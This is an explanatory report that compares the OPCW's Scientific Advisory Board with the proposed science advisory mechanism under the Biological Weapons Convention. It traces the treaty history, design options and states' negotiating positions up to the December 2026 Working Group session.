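# The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board as a model for a science body under the Biological Weapons Convention

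## What is the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and what has the Biological Weapons Convention had instead?

The Scientific Advisory Board (SAB) is a group of 25 scientists who advise the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no such board. Its member countries have exchanged proposals for a scientific review body since 1980, and since 2023 they have been negotiating a science and technology advisory mechanism.

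### The two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons, but it has no inspectors and no organisation to run it. States parties hold a Review Conference roughly every five years and a shorter Meeting of States Parties each year. A small secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), serves them from within the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. States must renew the ISU's mandate, staffing and budget at every Review Conference, according to *Within the next 5 to 10 years, it would probably be possible…*, a 2021 blog essay from The Trench. States parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

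Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) two decades later, in 1992. Countries began signing it in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. Under the CWC's *Article VIII*, the OPCW consists of a Conference of all states parties that meets every year, an Executive Council of 41 of them, and a Technical Secretariat in The Hague, where a Director-General heads a staff that includes the inspectors. The Conference is supposed to seek consensus on matters of substance. If it still has none after a 24-hour delay, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting decides. A scientific body under the BWC would have no Director-General to advise and no vote to break a deadlock.

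### How the chemical board works

France proposed a scientific advisory council in 1987, while the chemical treaty was still under negotiation, arguing that new science could undermine verification. The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* traces what followed. Negotiators left the wording vague on how the Director-General and the states would divide control of the board, which allowed everyone to accept it. The commission that prepared the OPCW's launch then failed for four years to agree on terms of reference. But the treaty already required a board, and states adopted the terms on 5 December 1997, in the OPCW's first year. The board first met in September 1998. BWC states have no such obligation, so they have to agree that they want a body before they can settle how it should work.

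Two paragraphs of Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention give the board its legal basis. Paragraph 21(h) requires the Conference to direct the Director-General to set up the board, so that he or she can give specialised advice to the Conference, the Council or individual states. Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for how the board runs. The board's advice therefore reaches governments through the Director-General.

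OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), a booklet that also contains the board's rules of procedure, fills in the rest:

- **Members.** Any state party may nominate one or more experts. The Director-General picks the 25 in consultation with states, looking for a spread of scientific fields and a fair distribution across regions. Members come from universities, research institutes, the chemical industry and defence organisations, and serve in their individual capacity. A term lasts three years, and a member may serve two in a row.
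- **Chair.** The members elect a chair and vice-chair from among themselves every year, by consensus.
- **Temporary working groups.** After consulting the board, the Director-General can set up a group of outside experts under a board member, with a written mandate that fixes the question and the deadline. The board may comment on the group's report but must attach it to its own annual report unmodified.
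- **Reports.** The board adopts its reports by consensus. Where members cannot agree on conclusions or recommendations, the report reflects the minority view "as appropriate". Deliberations take place behind closed doors.

The board has limited funding. In OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), the revised founding decision, states agreed that the regular budget would pay for travel and daily expenses at one meeting a year. Any other meeting had to be held at no cost to the organisation. Voluntary contributions to a trust fund help cover the remaining costs, and the European Union paid for four workshops in 2016 and 2017.

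The board's reports go first to the Director-General, who writes a formal response, and states receive both documents. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-First Session* (2021) records a senior official telling the board that, to protect its independence, states stay out of its dialogue with the Director-General apart from noting the response. Response times vary. The OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* document list has a session report dated 1 September 2023 and a response dated 27 September, while the response after the November 2020 session took three months.

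In *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, Forman, Stevance and Popovici (2025) argue that the response highlights findings relevant to the issues the OPCW and its members face at the time, so diplomats can see why a technical point concerns them. They see no exact BWC counterpart but suggest that a respected UN disarmament official might write something similar.

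Every five years the board also produces a long review of science and technology for the CWC's Review Conference. The review for the 2018 conference drew on 27 meetings and workshops and 33 published reports, according to the OPCW's *Science Advice, Science Diplomacy and Science Communication*. Some of the board's work already covers biology. One temporary working group reported in 2014 on the convergence of chemistry and biology, and another in 2023 on the analysis of biological toxins. The latest group, on artificial intelligence, reported in March 2026.

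### From a question about tear gas to a decision by states

The board's advice on chemicals that act on the central nervous system shows the full process and how slow it can be. These chemicals include the opioid fentanyl, which doctors use safely under controlled conditions. The CWC permits some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, provided the types and quantities fit that purpose. This left room for dispute over whether police could spray an anaesthetic-like drug to incapacitate a crowd or hostage-takers.

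In its April 2003 report to the first CWC Review Conference, the board noted that the science of incapacitating agents was changing fast. OPCW's *Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017) collects this and later statements. The Director-General's request that contributed to the eventual decision was narrower and concerned which riot control agents, meaning tear gas and similar irritants, states must declare. The board answered on 27 March 2017. Its report of 30 April 2018 for the fourth Review Conference included an annex identifying such agents, and the Director-General responded to that report on 1 June 2018.

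In defining riot control agents, the board also had to identify chemicals that fall outside the definition. Its findings appear in the preamble of a decision that states later adopted, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). Riot control agents irritate the senses, and the effect soon passes. Chemicals that act mainly on the central nervous system usually have effects beyond temporary irritation, so they don't meet the treaty's definition. As aerosols, they can also have "a very low safety margin", because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the user needs a rapid effect. The board noted that their use in law enforcement had already caused deaths and permanent harm.

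None of this settled the legal question, which the board did not try to answer. Australia, the United States and Switzerland initiated a decision on it, according to the Swiss government's *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021). The Executive Council recommended the decision on 11 March 2021, and the Conference adopted it on 1 December 2021. OPCW (2021) listed 52 co-sponsors. Under the decision, states understand the aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals to be inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Because that understanding rests on the current state of science, they also asked the Director-General to have the board keep the subject under review.

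Russia voted against the decision. Its envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision contradicted the treaty and failed to specify which chemicals it covered, when some 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. The decision has no list of chemicals, but it covers only aerosols for law enforcement and expressly leaves other permitted uses alone, so his point about farming and medicine seems weak. The Conference could outvote Russia, which matters more for the comparison with the BWC. Under a consensus rule, the same objection would have blocked the decision.

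The board continued working on the subject, as requested. At the board's June 2022 session, the Director-General asked for its updated thoughts (OPCW, 2022). In 2025, the board recommended that the organisation consider a workshop on the science before the next Review Conference (OPCW, 2025).

### Where the board's influence runs out

Advice seems to lead so directly to a decision only rarely. *The Provision and Adoption of Scientific Advice* (2024), an unsigned blog post and so a weak source, says that few formal decisions have adopted the board's advice outright. It names two, one on low concentration limits for declaring certain chemicals and one on creating an advisory board for education and outreach. Other decisions only refer to the board's advice as useful information. The post also warns that people can take scientific advice out of context for political arguments, but it gives no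 example.

Counting only formal decisions understates the board's influence, however. The Secretariat can act on technical advice within its own operations, and governments can use it without waiting for a vote. Forman and colleagues give the example of the United Kingdom, which updated how it implements the treaty at home after the answer to a 2016 question about the molecular structure of the chemicals on the treaty's control lists. They also describe a general weakness of international advisory bodies. Advice affects national policy only if delegations take it back to their capitals, and the board's terms of reference do not oblige them to do so.

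The Director-General appoints the board's members, can put items on their agenda, approves the working groups and can dismiss a member for just cause. This keeps governments at a distance from the scientists, but it also makes the board's independence depend a good deal on one official.

### Science review under the biological treaty

Article XII of the BWC provided for a single conference, five years after the treaty entered into force, that had to consider relevant new scientific and technological developments. States have continued to do this at later Review Conferences, using background papers by the secretariat and any papers governments choose to submit. Between the Eighth Review Conference in 2016 and the Ninth in 2022, Forman and colleagues counted papers on science topics or science advice from only twelve states parties and from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing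 countries. No standing group of scientists pulls this material together, and no institution has the job of acting on it.

In the mid-1990s states began negotiating a binding protocol to give the Biological Weapons Convention verification measures and an organisation like the OPCW to run them. The talks collapsed in 2001, and states settled for a programme of annual meetings. Experts met in the summer and the Meeting of States Parties followed towards the end of the year. Science and technology was a regular agenda item from 2011. The pandemic delayed the 2020 expert meetings until 2021.

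These meetings had many critics. In April 2016 technical experts and science advisers from 13 countries discussed the problems at a roundtable, which IAP's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* reported on for the world's science academies. Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli (2021) summarise the complaints in *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. States fixed the topics five years ahead, which made it hard to take up fast-moving developments in time. Non-specialists and policy arguments took up too much of the discussion. Invited scientists described advances in their field without explaining what these meant for the treaty. Useful contributions at side events rarely entered the formal record, and states' specific questions often went unanswered.

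A better agenda would have fixed some of this, but the expert meetings' conclusions would still have had to wait for the next Review Conference. States do not agree that the annual Meeting of States Parties may take substantive decisions, and Iran has consistently opposed giving it that power. The 2016 Review Conference ended without a final declaration, and states needed a special meeting a year later just to agree on a new work programme and budget. The OPCW is less exposed to this kind of failure because its annual Conference can keep the organisation running even when a review ends without agreement.

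### Proposals from 1980 to 2019

Governments have been proposing remedies for more than four decades. The table lists the main ones, most of which Revill and colleagues collected from BWC conference papers.

| Year | Who proposed it | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Argentina | A system for the periodic evaluation of science and technology |
| 1986 | Soviet Union, Hungary, East Germany | A group of scientific experts to study new biology relevant to compliance |
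| 2001 | Drafters of the protocol | An optional Scientific Advisory Board within a new organisation |
| 2001 | European Union | A Scientific Advisory Panel, after the protocol talks had failed |
| 2006 | Twelve Latin American states | A flexible follow-up mechanism built on meetings of government experts |
| 2016 | Russia | A Scientific Advisory Committee to assess developments open to misuse or of benefit to the treaty |
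| 2019 | Germany, with the Netherlands and Sweden | A Scientific and Technological Experts Advisory Forum to advise states parties |

The draft protocol of 2001 came closest to the CWC model and borrowed much of its wording. But the CWC requires its Conference to have a board set up, while the draft only allowed the new organisation's conference to do so, using the word "may". The Trench takes this as evidence that negotiators never came near agreement on the principle, which seems a fair reading after more than five years of talks.

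Later proposals differed over who should do the reviewing and why. In 2016 the United Kingdom wanted a group of government experts, while Spain asked for a politically independent process. Iran stressed how a review could help cooperation and technology sharing.

Revill and colleagues surveyed all 183 states then party to the treaty and received replies from 42, too few to represent the whole membership. Of those, 39 called a review mechanism important or essential. Doubters objected that it made little sense without verification, or that it should wait until there was an institution to promote the international cooperation that Article X of the treaty calls for. Supporters disagreed about who should take part, with 23 respondents preferring a body with limited membership, as the OPCW has, and 12 preferring some form of open participation. Revill and colleagues suggested that states might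 combine the two.

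## Which features of the chemical board would the biological body keep, and which would it change?

Under the draft that states are negotiating, the biological body would keep the core of the OPCW's board, a committee of up to 25 scientists who serve as individuals, adopt reports by consensus and can call on temporary working groups. It would add a larger group to which every state party may send an expert. The biggest change is that states would do much of the work of the OPCW's Director-General, including choosing the committee's members, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no such official.

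### Three designs

Revill and colleagues worked out the main options in their 2021 study for UNIDIR. They reviewed 20 advisory bodies outside the BWC, interviewed 19 people with experience of such bodies, examined past BWC proposals and surveyed governments. They developed three designs and gave a rough annual cost for each, excluding interpretation costs.

The limited-participation design loosely follows the OPCW board. States nominate 20 to 30 experts, who serve at most two three-year terms and elect their own chair. The Review Conference sets their topics, and the chairs of the BWC's annual meetings can add others between conferences. The experts meet in Geneva for a week and again for three days to write their report. This would cost about $405,000 a year, or $330,000 if they drafted the report online. A stable group has time to learn the treaty and find out what diplomats need. But 25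 people can't cover all the biology that bears on the treaty, so they would need working groups or a list of outside experts. The BWC also has no obvious person to pick the members.

In the open-ended design, any state party can send one or two experts, at its own expense, to a single week-long meeting each year. The estimated cost of $319,000 includes travel for 20 experts from low- and middle-income countries. An open meeting brings in more fields and regions and spreads knowledge among attendees. Some governments also see taking part as a right. The main drawback is turnover, which may leave experts knowing too little about the treaty to write workable recommendations. One interviewee added that large open meetings can look political, because countries send whomever they want.

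In the hybrid design, government nominees and some invited outside scientists first hold a week-long open meeting, and a member of the ISU writes a factual report. A committee of 20 experts chosen by the chair of the Meeting of States Parties then turns that report into short briefings and, where appropriate, recommendations. The estimated cost is about $400,000.

The largest cost in all three designs is one full-time post in the ISU, at $188,580. Revill and colleagues estimated that many states would pay less than $100 a year under any of the designs, so cost seems a weak reason for choosing between them. They also noted that the first two designs would be more alike in practice than on paper, because a small board would need working groups to widen its expertise and many states would never send anyone to an open meeting.

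### What governments wanted in 2021

The study's survey was anonymous and voluntary, and UNIDIR followed up with governments by email and telephone. Of the 42 states that replied, 17 belonged to the Western Group, 18 to the non-aligned group and seven to the Eastern European Group. Thirty-nine of the 42 favoured a mechanism, but the governments that replied were probably keener on the subject than the rest, so the result doesn't show that nine in ten members wanted one.

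The Western and non-aligned groups each included supporters of both limited and open membership. The groups differed more clearly on the body's purpose. Among non-aligned respondents, 16 of 17 rated international cooperation as an important or essential subject for the body, compared with 7 of 16 Western respondents. All 41 states that answered the question rated risks from new science as important or essential.

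A wider bargain might win over the doubters, who wanted verification or an institution for cooperation, but a different membership rule would not. Revill and colleagues thought a science advisory mechanism was unlikely to win consensus except as part of a package, and states have since negotiated it alongside the cooperation mechanism.

### The mechanism in the draft decision

CBW Events, which publishes Richard Guthrie's daily reports from BWC meetings, recorded in 2024 that most delegates who stated a preference were happy with the hybrid model. Later that year, according to CBW Events, the Working Group's chair proposed a Review Group open to all states and a Reporting Committee of 25 experts.

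The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, dated 1 October 2025, contains a full set of rules for the two bodies. States amended them in February and August 2026, and the ISU circulated the latest version, Rev.7, on 27 August. Agreement on any paragraph is provisional until states adopt the whole report.

Each state party could nominate one expert to the Review Group, which would meet for four days a year, in person or online, and write a broad review of its assigned topics. The Reporting Committee would meet twice a year for three days and write a report with findings and recommendations, taking that review into account. The nominees would have to agree on the text themselves, unlike in UNIDIR's hybrid, where an ISU staff member wrote the first report.

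The committee would draw its members from the same kinds of institution as the OPCW's board does. The October 2025 list of qualifications also repeats, almost word for word, a passage from Russia's 2016 proposal for a 20-member committee.

The October text is inconsistent about how states would appoint the committee. One paragraph has them draw its members from the Review Group, where each country has a single nominee, while another lets a state put forward several candidates. Under the first rule, a country with five leading virologists could offer only one of them.

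In February 2026 states agreed that the Review Conference would appoint the committee, and a two-step procedure began to gain support. The mechanism's chair would consult states and compile a list from their nominations, and the Review Conference would adopt the list as a package. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) points out that there is no chair until a conference creates the mechanism, so nobody can compile the first list. A one-off arrangement for the first round looks unavoidable. In August states agreed new wording on the committee's composition, under which they would meet informally to choose a replacement when a member leaves early. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this avoids paying for a formal meeting.

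Term lengths raise a similar problem. Experts would generally serve three years, renewable once, as at the OPCW. In the first intake, a lottery would give some of them two years so that they don't all leave together. But the October text leaves the length of a committee member's term blank. If it were three years, seats would fall vacant about two years before the next appointing conference, which meets roughly every five years. Russia proposed five-year terms for its version in 2016, as did Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden for theirs in 2019.

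Temporary working groups would have at most 15 members and a narrow question. In the October text, the mechanism's chair proposes a group after consulting the committee. The proposal then goes through a written silence procedure, in which it passes unless a state objects by a deadline. The group also needs enough money to start. In February 2026, states added a 60-day notice period, which the group's members can agree to shorten if the question is urgent.

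Assessed contributions, the fees that states parties owe, would pay for the regular meetings and committee members' participation. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records agreement on funding committee members and on using both assessed and voluntary money for working groups. The October text has no such provision for Review Group experts' travel. Unless donors pay for it, some poorer countries may have to follow the Review Group, the open half of the mechanism, by video link.

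The same text would add three full-time posts to the ISU, which had three staff at the time of the UNIDIR study. If all three posts were at the grade UNIDIR assumed, they would cost about $566,000 a year at 2021 prices, more than the full cost of any of UNIDIR's three designs. In February, states agreed on wording for a larger ISU but left the staff numbers open.

The table compares the OPCW's board with the draft, using the October 2025 text and the changes reported up to August 2026.

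| Feature | OPCW Scientific Advisory Board | Draft BWC advisory mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A requirement in the treaty | A conference decision, which the Review Conference may or may not renew |
| Size | One board of 25 | A Review Group with one expert per state, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 |
| Nomination | One or more experts per state | One per state for the Review Group; October text inconsistent on the committee |
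| Appointment | Director-General, in consultation with states | Review Conference for the committee; states' nominees join the Review Group directly |
| Term | Three years, at most two in a row | Three years, renewable once; committee term blank in the October text |
| Chair | Members elect one every year | States appoint one every year |
| Topics | Questions from the Director-General, plus the board's own proposals | Broad themes from the Review Conference, specific topics from the annual meeting |
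| Meetings | Regular budget pays for travel to one a year, under the 2004 decision | Four days for the Review Group, six for the committee |
| Temporary working groups | Director-General sets them up after consulting the board | Chair proposes them; any state can object |
| Minority views | In the report "as appropriate" | In the reports of all three kinds of body |
| Route to governments | Through the Director-General, who adds a response | Annual reporting through the Review Group, and a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |
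| Removing a member | Director-General, for just cause | Chair and vice-chairs |

The rule on minority views is slightly firmer than the OPCW's, and it matches what 24 of 40 respondents wanted in 2021. But each report as a whole would still need consensus, so a member could in principle block a report even if it recorded the dissent. That risk is greater in a group of perhaps a hundred or more nominees than on a board of 25.

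The method of choosing the chair goes against the survey, in which 23 of 40 respondents supported letting the members elect their leaders and 14 supported appointment by states. The chair would matter more in the biological body than at the OPCW, because the chair and two deputies would preside over both standing bodies and lead the working groups.

Some of this is still open. On 19 August 2026, Pakistan's delegate, who was leading informal talks on the mechanism, listed ten paragraphs and one rule that needed work, according to a United Nations transcript. States settled several of them by the end of that week, but the transcript of the closing meeting shows they had not agreed on the wording on gender balance and geographical representation, or on where to put the words "by consensus".

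### Doing without a Director-General

At the OPCW, one official picks the scientists, asks them questions, sets up their working groups and responds to their reports. The draft divides the first three jobs among the Review Conference, the annual Meeting of States Parties and the mechanism's chair, but it doesn't assign anyone to respond to the reports.

The OPCW's Director-General usually puts specific questions to the board, and the board has often suggested topics that a working group later took up. This exchange matters because governments don't always ask questions that science can answer. Revill and colleagues cite a 2001 workshop paper that described the board as a "dumping ground" for awkward issues that only seemed technical. To guard against this, the European Union's science advisers use a scoping paper to define the question before anyone tries to answer it.

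In the draft BWC mechanism, the Review Conference would choose broad themes and the annual meeting could assign specific topics within them. Revill and colleagues had warned that topics fixed every five years leave little room for urgent developments, and one of their respondents insisted that the choice of topics must not be open to a veto. The October text partly addresses these concerns by allowing the mechanism to propose topics itself and members to put any item within the mandate on their own body's agenda.

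If a new method of making a toxin appeared in 2029, the OPCW's Director-General could consult the board and set up a working group. Under the BWC, the committee could discuss the method at its next meeting, but a dedicated group would need approval through the silence procedure. A single government could block the group by objecting, and the one most likely to object might be the one with the most to lose from scrutiny.

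The Director-General makes the final choice of members for the OPCW board. If a Review Conference chose the biological body's members by consensus, a single government could reject a scientist whose views it disliked. Adopting the list as a package would make it harder to reject individual scientists, but a dispute over one could then delay the appointment of all 25.

The draft has no equivalent to the Director-General's written response to the board's reports. The October text provides only for an annual summary from the chair, with a factual overview of the mechanism's activities. Under that text, the committee's own report would go to the annual meeting together with the Review Group's review. In August 2026, according to CBW Events, states changed the reporting rules so that the Review Group reports to them every year. This seems to mean that the independent committee's findings would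 reach governments through the Review Group, the larger group of national nominees. If so, scientists nominated by individual governments would have roughly the role that the Director-General has at the OPCW, and they would have to agree among themselves.

The lack of a powerful official also has an advantage, since no one person in the BWC could pack the committee or refuse to set up a working group. But governments would hold those powers instead, and an independent board is meant largely to protect the scientists from governments.

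The mechanism would also need periodic renewal. Under a paragraph that the chair read out in August 2026, recorded in a United Nations transcript, the Review Conference would review the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate. The OPCW's board does not need to be renewed in this way. A BWC committee that published an unwelcome finding the year before a Review Conference might lose its mandate as a result.

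### How much to copy

The International Science Council (2025) argues for a dedicated mechanism because the BWC has relied on ad hoc panels and occasional national submissions. A permanent body could give timely advice to every state party, whatever that state's scientific resources. This is a good argument for a standing body, but not necessarily for one modelled on the OPCW's board.

The best reason for copying the board is that a small, fairly stable group can learn what a treaty needs. An interviewee who had worked with such a body told Revill and colleagues that 25 members were enough to bring in different disciplines and schools of thought while remaining manageable. The Reporting Committee keeps the small, fairly stable membership and the principle that members don't represent their governments. CBW Events noted in 2025 that government representatives would fill the committee's counterpart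 in the cooperation mechanism, so that body's selection rules were of limited use as a precedent.

In a 2009 doctoral thesis that Revill and colleagues cite, Katie Smallwood argued that some members of the chemical board had kept or built very close relationships with their national delegations, even though the Director-General had appointed them. Members whom states appoint directly would presumably be at least as likely to have such ties. The October 2025 draft addresses this risk with disclosure of conflicts of interest and a code of conduct, and 24 of 39 survey respondents had backed declarations of competing interests. Disclosure can reveal a consultancy contract, but it is less likely to reveal a scientist's wish to stay on good terms with the ministry that nominated them.

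Losing experienced members is another known problem. In 2009 the Director-General made an exception and extended the terms of five board members to avoid what he called "a severe gap" in expertise. The BWC draft would reduce the problem by staggering the first terms, but it has no official who could grant such an extension.

The OPCW's board has also always drawn on expertise from outside its 25 members. Before the first three CWC Review Conferences, it held workshops with the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, the field's global scientific body. Smallwood found that the workshop reports heavily influenced the board's advice to the first two conferences. These workshops are a precedent for the open half of the hybrid. An important difference is that the chemists' union brought in outside scientists, whereas the Review Group would consist of one nominee per government.

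Some World Health Organization committees have recruited through open calls, which let scientists apply without a government's backing. Researchers who studied those committees thought that open calls made recruitment more transparent and membership more diverse, and one of UNIDIR's interviewees said that nomination by states can shrink the pool of candidates. The BWC draft admits only citizens of states parties, and only governments can nominate members of the two standing bodies. Working groups would be more open, because their chairs could bring in specialists from universities and industry. An open call for the committee, with states choosing from the applicants, would widen the pool and leave the final decision with governments, many of which are unlikely to give it up.

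Participants in a trial run of a BWC advisory body, which the InterAcademy Partnership (2024) organised, stressed both independence and a transparent process. The draft follows the OPCW in keeping deliberations closed. This seems the better choice for a body of government nominees, because scientists can contradict their own governments more easily in private. Outsiders could still see where the experts disagreed, because the published reports would include minority views.

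There is also a case for copying less and writing fewer rules. In February 2026 delegates argued at length over which reports each body should produce and whether these should be "factual" or "substantive". The wording of a question affects the answer, and the experts may know things that the people asking do not. CBW Events comments that people without experience of science advice often expect a question to lead directly to an answer and then to policy. Strict reporting rules could make it harder to resolve problems with a question. The OPCW's board can discuss a badly framed question with the Director-General before answering it. A BWC committee would need its chair, or the new staff in the ISU, to do the same with governments.

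## What have states agreed and disputed since the 2022 Review Conference?

By the end of August 2026, states had provisionally agreed on most of the text for a science mechanism, but they were still arguing about who would control it. They had not yet adopted a decision when the Working Group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026.

### What the Ninth Review Conference decided

Delegates at the Ninth Review Conference, held in Geneva in November and December 2022, discussed proposals for a science mechanism in some detail. In the final week they removed more and more of that detail as they sought consensus, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Only the two sentences in paragraph 19 of the conference's decisions remained.

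The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) records states' decision to develop, "with a view to establishing", a mechanism to review relevant science and technology and advise them on it. In the same paragraph, states ask the Working Group for "appropriate recommendations" so that the mechanism can be established. The paragraph does not cover membership, appointments, reporting or funding, and it commits states only to developing the mechanism, not to establishing it.

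Paragraph 18 uses the same formula for the cooperation mechanism, except that it requires the mechanism to be "open to all States Parties". Paragraph 19 doesn't specify who may take part in the science mechanism, which left room for a small expert committee.

The same conference created the Working Group and gave it seven other topics, including verification, national implementation and finance. The conference allowed 60 days of substantive meetings between 2023 and 2026 and urged the group to finish before the end of 2025. The group works by consensus. Its report goes to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if states ask for one.

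### From the 2024 package to the last scheduled session

States nearly took the earlier route. On 8 December 2024, the Working Group's chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, issued a draft decision that would have created both mechanisms at a Special Conference in 2025. Russia blocked it on the session's second-to-last evening, citing an interpretation of the group's mandate that the plan's supporters rejected.

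The mandate leaves some room for argument. The group is supposed to adopt a report "at the completion of its work" and then send that report to a conference, but in December 2024 most of the seven topics were unfinished. Thirty-nine states, most of them European, defended the plan in a joint paper. They still couldn't go ahead without Russia, because past practice meant a Special Conference would need consensus too.

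The 2024 package covered only the two mechanisms. In 2025 the chair first circulated a text on the seven topics and handled the mechanisms separately, but the BWC Working Group draft of 1 October 2025 combined the topics and mechanisms in one report. A dispute over verification or sanctions could therefore also delay the science body.

The December 2025 session ended without a final report. CBW Events reported that delegates had worked through about 20 of the draft's 29 pages and agreed on roughly half the text. They added a session in February 2026, using five days from the session planned for August.

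In February, the share of text that states had accepted formally or informally rose from about 60 to 75 per cent. Progress was slow, and the chair was visibly frustrated when Russia described the work as a "first reading". CBW Events also noted that few delegates had experience of science advice. Various organisations had worked hard to explain it to diplomats before 2022, but most of those diplomats had since changed posts.

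As the August session began, delegations objected in the formal meeting to paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, starting with the first. The chair set aside discussion of the role of consensus and the powers of the Meeting of States Parties, and later of economic sanctions. Small groups took up sanctions and most of the other open issues, and Pakistan led the group on science.

By the end of the week, states had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text formally or informally. That figure overstates how close the draft was to adoption, because it measures the amount of text rather than its importance. One of the remaining disputes is over the two words "by consensus".

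Most of what is known about individual states' positions in August comes from the United Nations' speech-recognition transcripts, which are not official records. The fullest transcript on the science mechanism is *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, from 18 August.

That day states also agreed that both bodies would hold their formal meetings in person in Geneva, though at South Korea's insistence the Reporting Committee may meet informally online. The October draft had let the Review Group meet online, so the in-person requirement makes travel money more important for experts from poorer countries. Donors could perhaps help, as they did in August, when a sponsorship programme brought 33 experts from developing countries to the session.

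CBW Events named Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. Their ministers met a week before the August session and agreed to cooperate more closely on subjects including the BWC. But the United States was also alone in its position on some points, so compromise by Iran and Russia alone would not have been enough to finish the text.

On the last day Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement in December "the whole process risks imploding". The chair was also concerned that if the Working Group's report only started another process, states might have to wait until the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, to put the results into practice.

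The latest known position is from 7 December 2026, when UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in a video message to the opening of the session that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no dedicated cooperation mechanism, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The session was due to end on 11 December, followed from 14 to 16 December by the annual Meeting of States Parties, which is to set the dates of the 2027 Review Conference.

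### How often the scientists would report

On 18 August, delegates spent half an hour discussing whether the Reporting Committee's annual report should go to states every year or only at the five-yearly Review Conference. The draft had the phrase "for consideration by the Review Conference" in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The chair asked whether he could remove the brackets. Nobody objected in time, so the phrase became agreed text.

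Russia then proposed deleting the next paragraph, on a consolidated report before each Review Conference, because it now seemed unnecessary. South Korea, the United Kingdom, France and Panama said they had misunderstood or missed the earlier decision, and several delegations asked to reopen it.

The United Kingdom argued that holding five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine the value of the advice. Panama said five years was too long to wait. Germany and Singapore also wanted more frequent reporting, and the United States proposed that the committee report every year to the Meeting of States Parties.

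Cuba replied that the text already provided for an annual report and that it couldn't accept the Meeting of States Parties as the recipient. Russia argued that Article XII of the Convention gave the review of science to the Review Conference. Iran wanted the committee's consolidated report to go to the Review Group, which would then send its own advice to the Review Conference. Germany pointed out that the committee might finish its report after the Review Group's last meeting before the conference.

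Russia's legal argument seems weak. Article XII requires Review Conferences to take new science into account, but that doesn't stop states from considering it in other years, as they did at their earlier expert meetings. Russia was probably more concerned about the role of the Meeting of States Parties, whose powers its delegate called "very contentious" in the same exchange.

Pakistan's small group found a compromise the next day. The Review Group would report annually, and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. CBW Events reported that states accepted the three paragraphs involved, which gave the United Kingdom and its allies annual reports while meeting Iran's対 preference for reporting through the Review Group. According to CBW Events, the wording has the Review Group report to "states parties" without naming the annual meeting. That probably made it easier for Russia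 and Cuba to accept, but it leaves open where governments would discuss the reports.

### Conflicts of interest

States have long agreed that the experts should serve as individuals, but they disagree about whether the experts should have to disclose interests that might affect their advice. Under the August draft, members of the Reporting Committee and the temporary working groups "should" send the ISU a statement about any activity that could affect their impartiality or the appearance of it.

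Russia saw no need for the paragraph. Its delegate said that Russia had no national practice of making conflict-of-interest statements and that people could use groundless accusations to block an expert's work. The delegate argued that the best guarantee of trust is that a state takes responsibility for the experts it nominates. But Russia was willing to make the absence of a conflict of interest one of the criteria governments consider when choosing their experts.

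The chair asked whether states would blame an expert who lied or the government that had put the expert forward. Cuba added that there was no way to verify the statements.

Poland's delegate replied that the OPCW board's rules contain a similar requirement and even invite members to report a colleague's possible conflict of interest. The delegate added that they had never seen a state abuse those rules to question a member's impartiality. Panama pointed out that the OPCW's rules also provide a remedy, asking the member to step back from the activity concerned or from the work altogether.

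India, by contrast, said that experience under treaties such as the CWC had raised concerns that conflicts of interest could become politicised, and it proposed a voluntary statement made in good faith. Panama objected that voluntary disclosure could undermine the mechanism.

Poland had the better evidence. Its delegate described specific rules and spoke from experience, while India gave no example of the abuse it feared. The delegate's experience suggests that a disclosure rule can work for years without being misused for political ends, though one person's experience can't show that abuse never happens.

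Other delegations tried to make the rule more useful. France wanted experts to file statements before appointment, so that states could reconsider their choice, and Peru wanted statements throughout a member's term. The United Kingdom suggested that the chair of the relevant body could review the membership of anyone who filed an inaccurate statement. Australia and the United States stressed that a conflict of interest needn't disqualify an expert. The most experienced people often have industry or government ties, and readers who know about those ties can take them into account.

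Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports and has served on advisory committees, noted that experts who make false declarations can damage their reputations and lose future roles and funding. This partly answers the chair's question about punishment. The threat works without any penalty from the BWC, but only if somebody discovers that the declaration was false.

Delegates didn't settle the paragraph on 18 August, and CBW Events reported no agreement on it later that week.

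### Geographical and gender balance

The draft also had bracketed wording on geographical and gender balance among the experts. Niger wanted the selection to reflect "equitable geographical representation", without the softer phrase "with due reflection of", because it wanted a result, not just an effort. South Africa, Panama, Algeria and Thailand were among the states that supported mentioning both representation and gender balance. Iran and Russia preferred to refer to equal opportunities for men and women.

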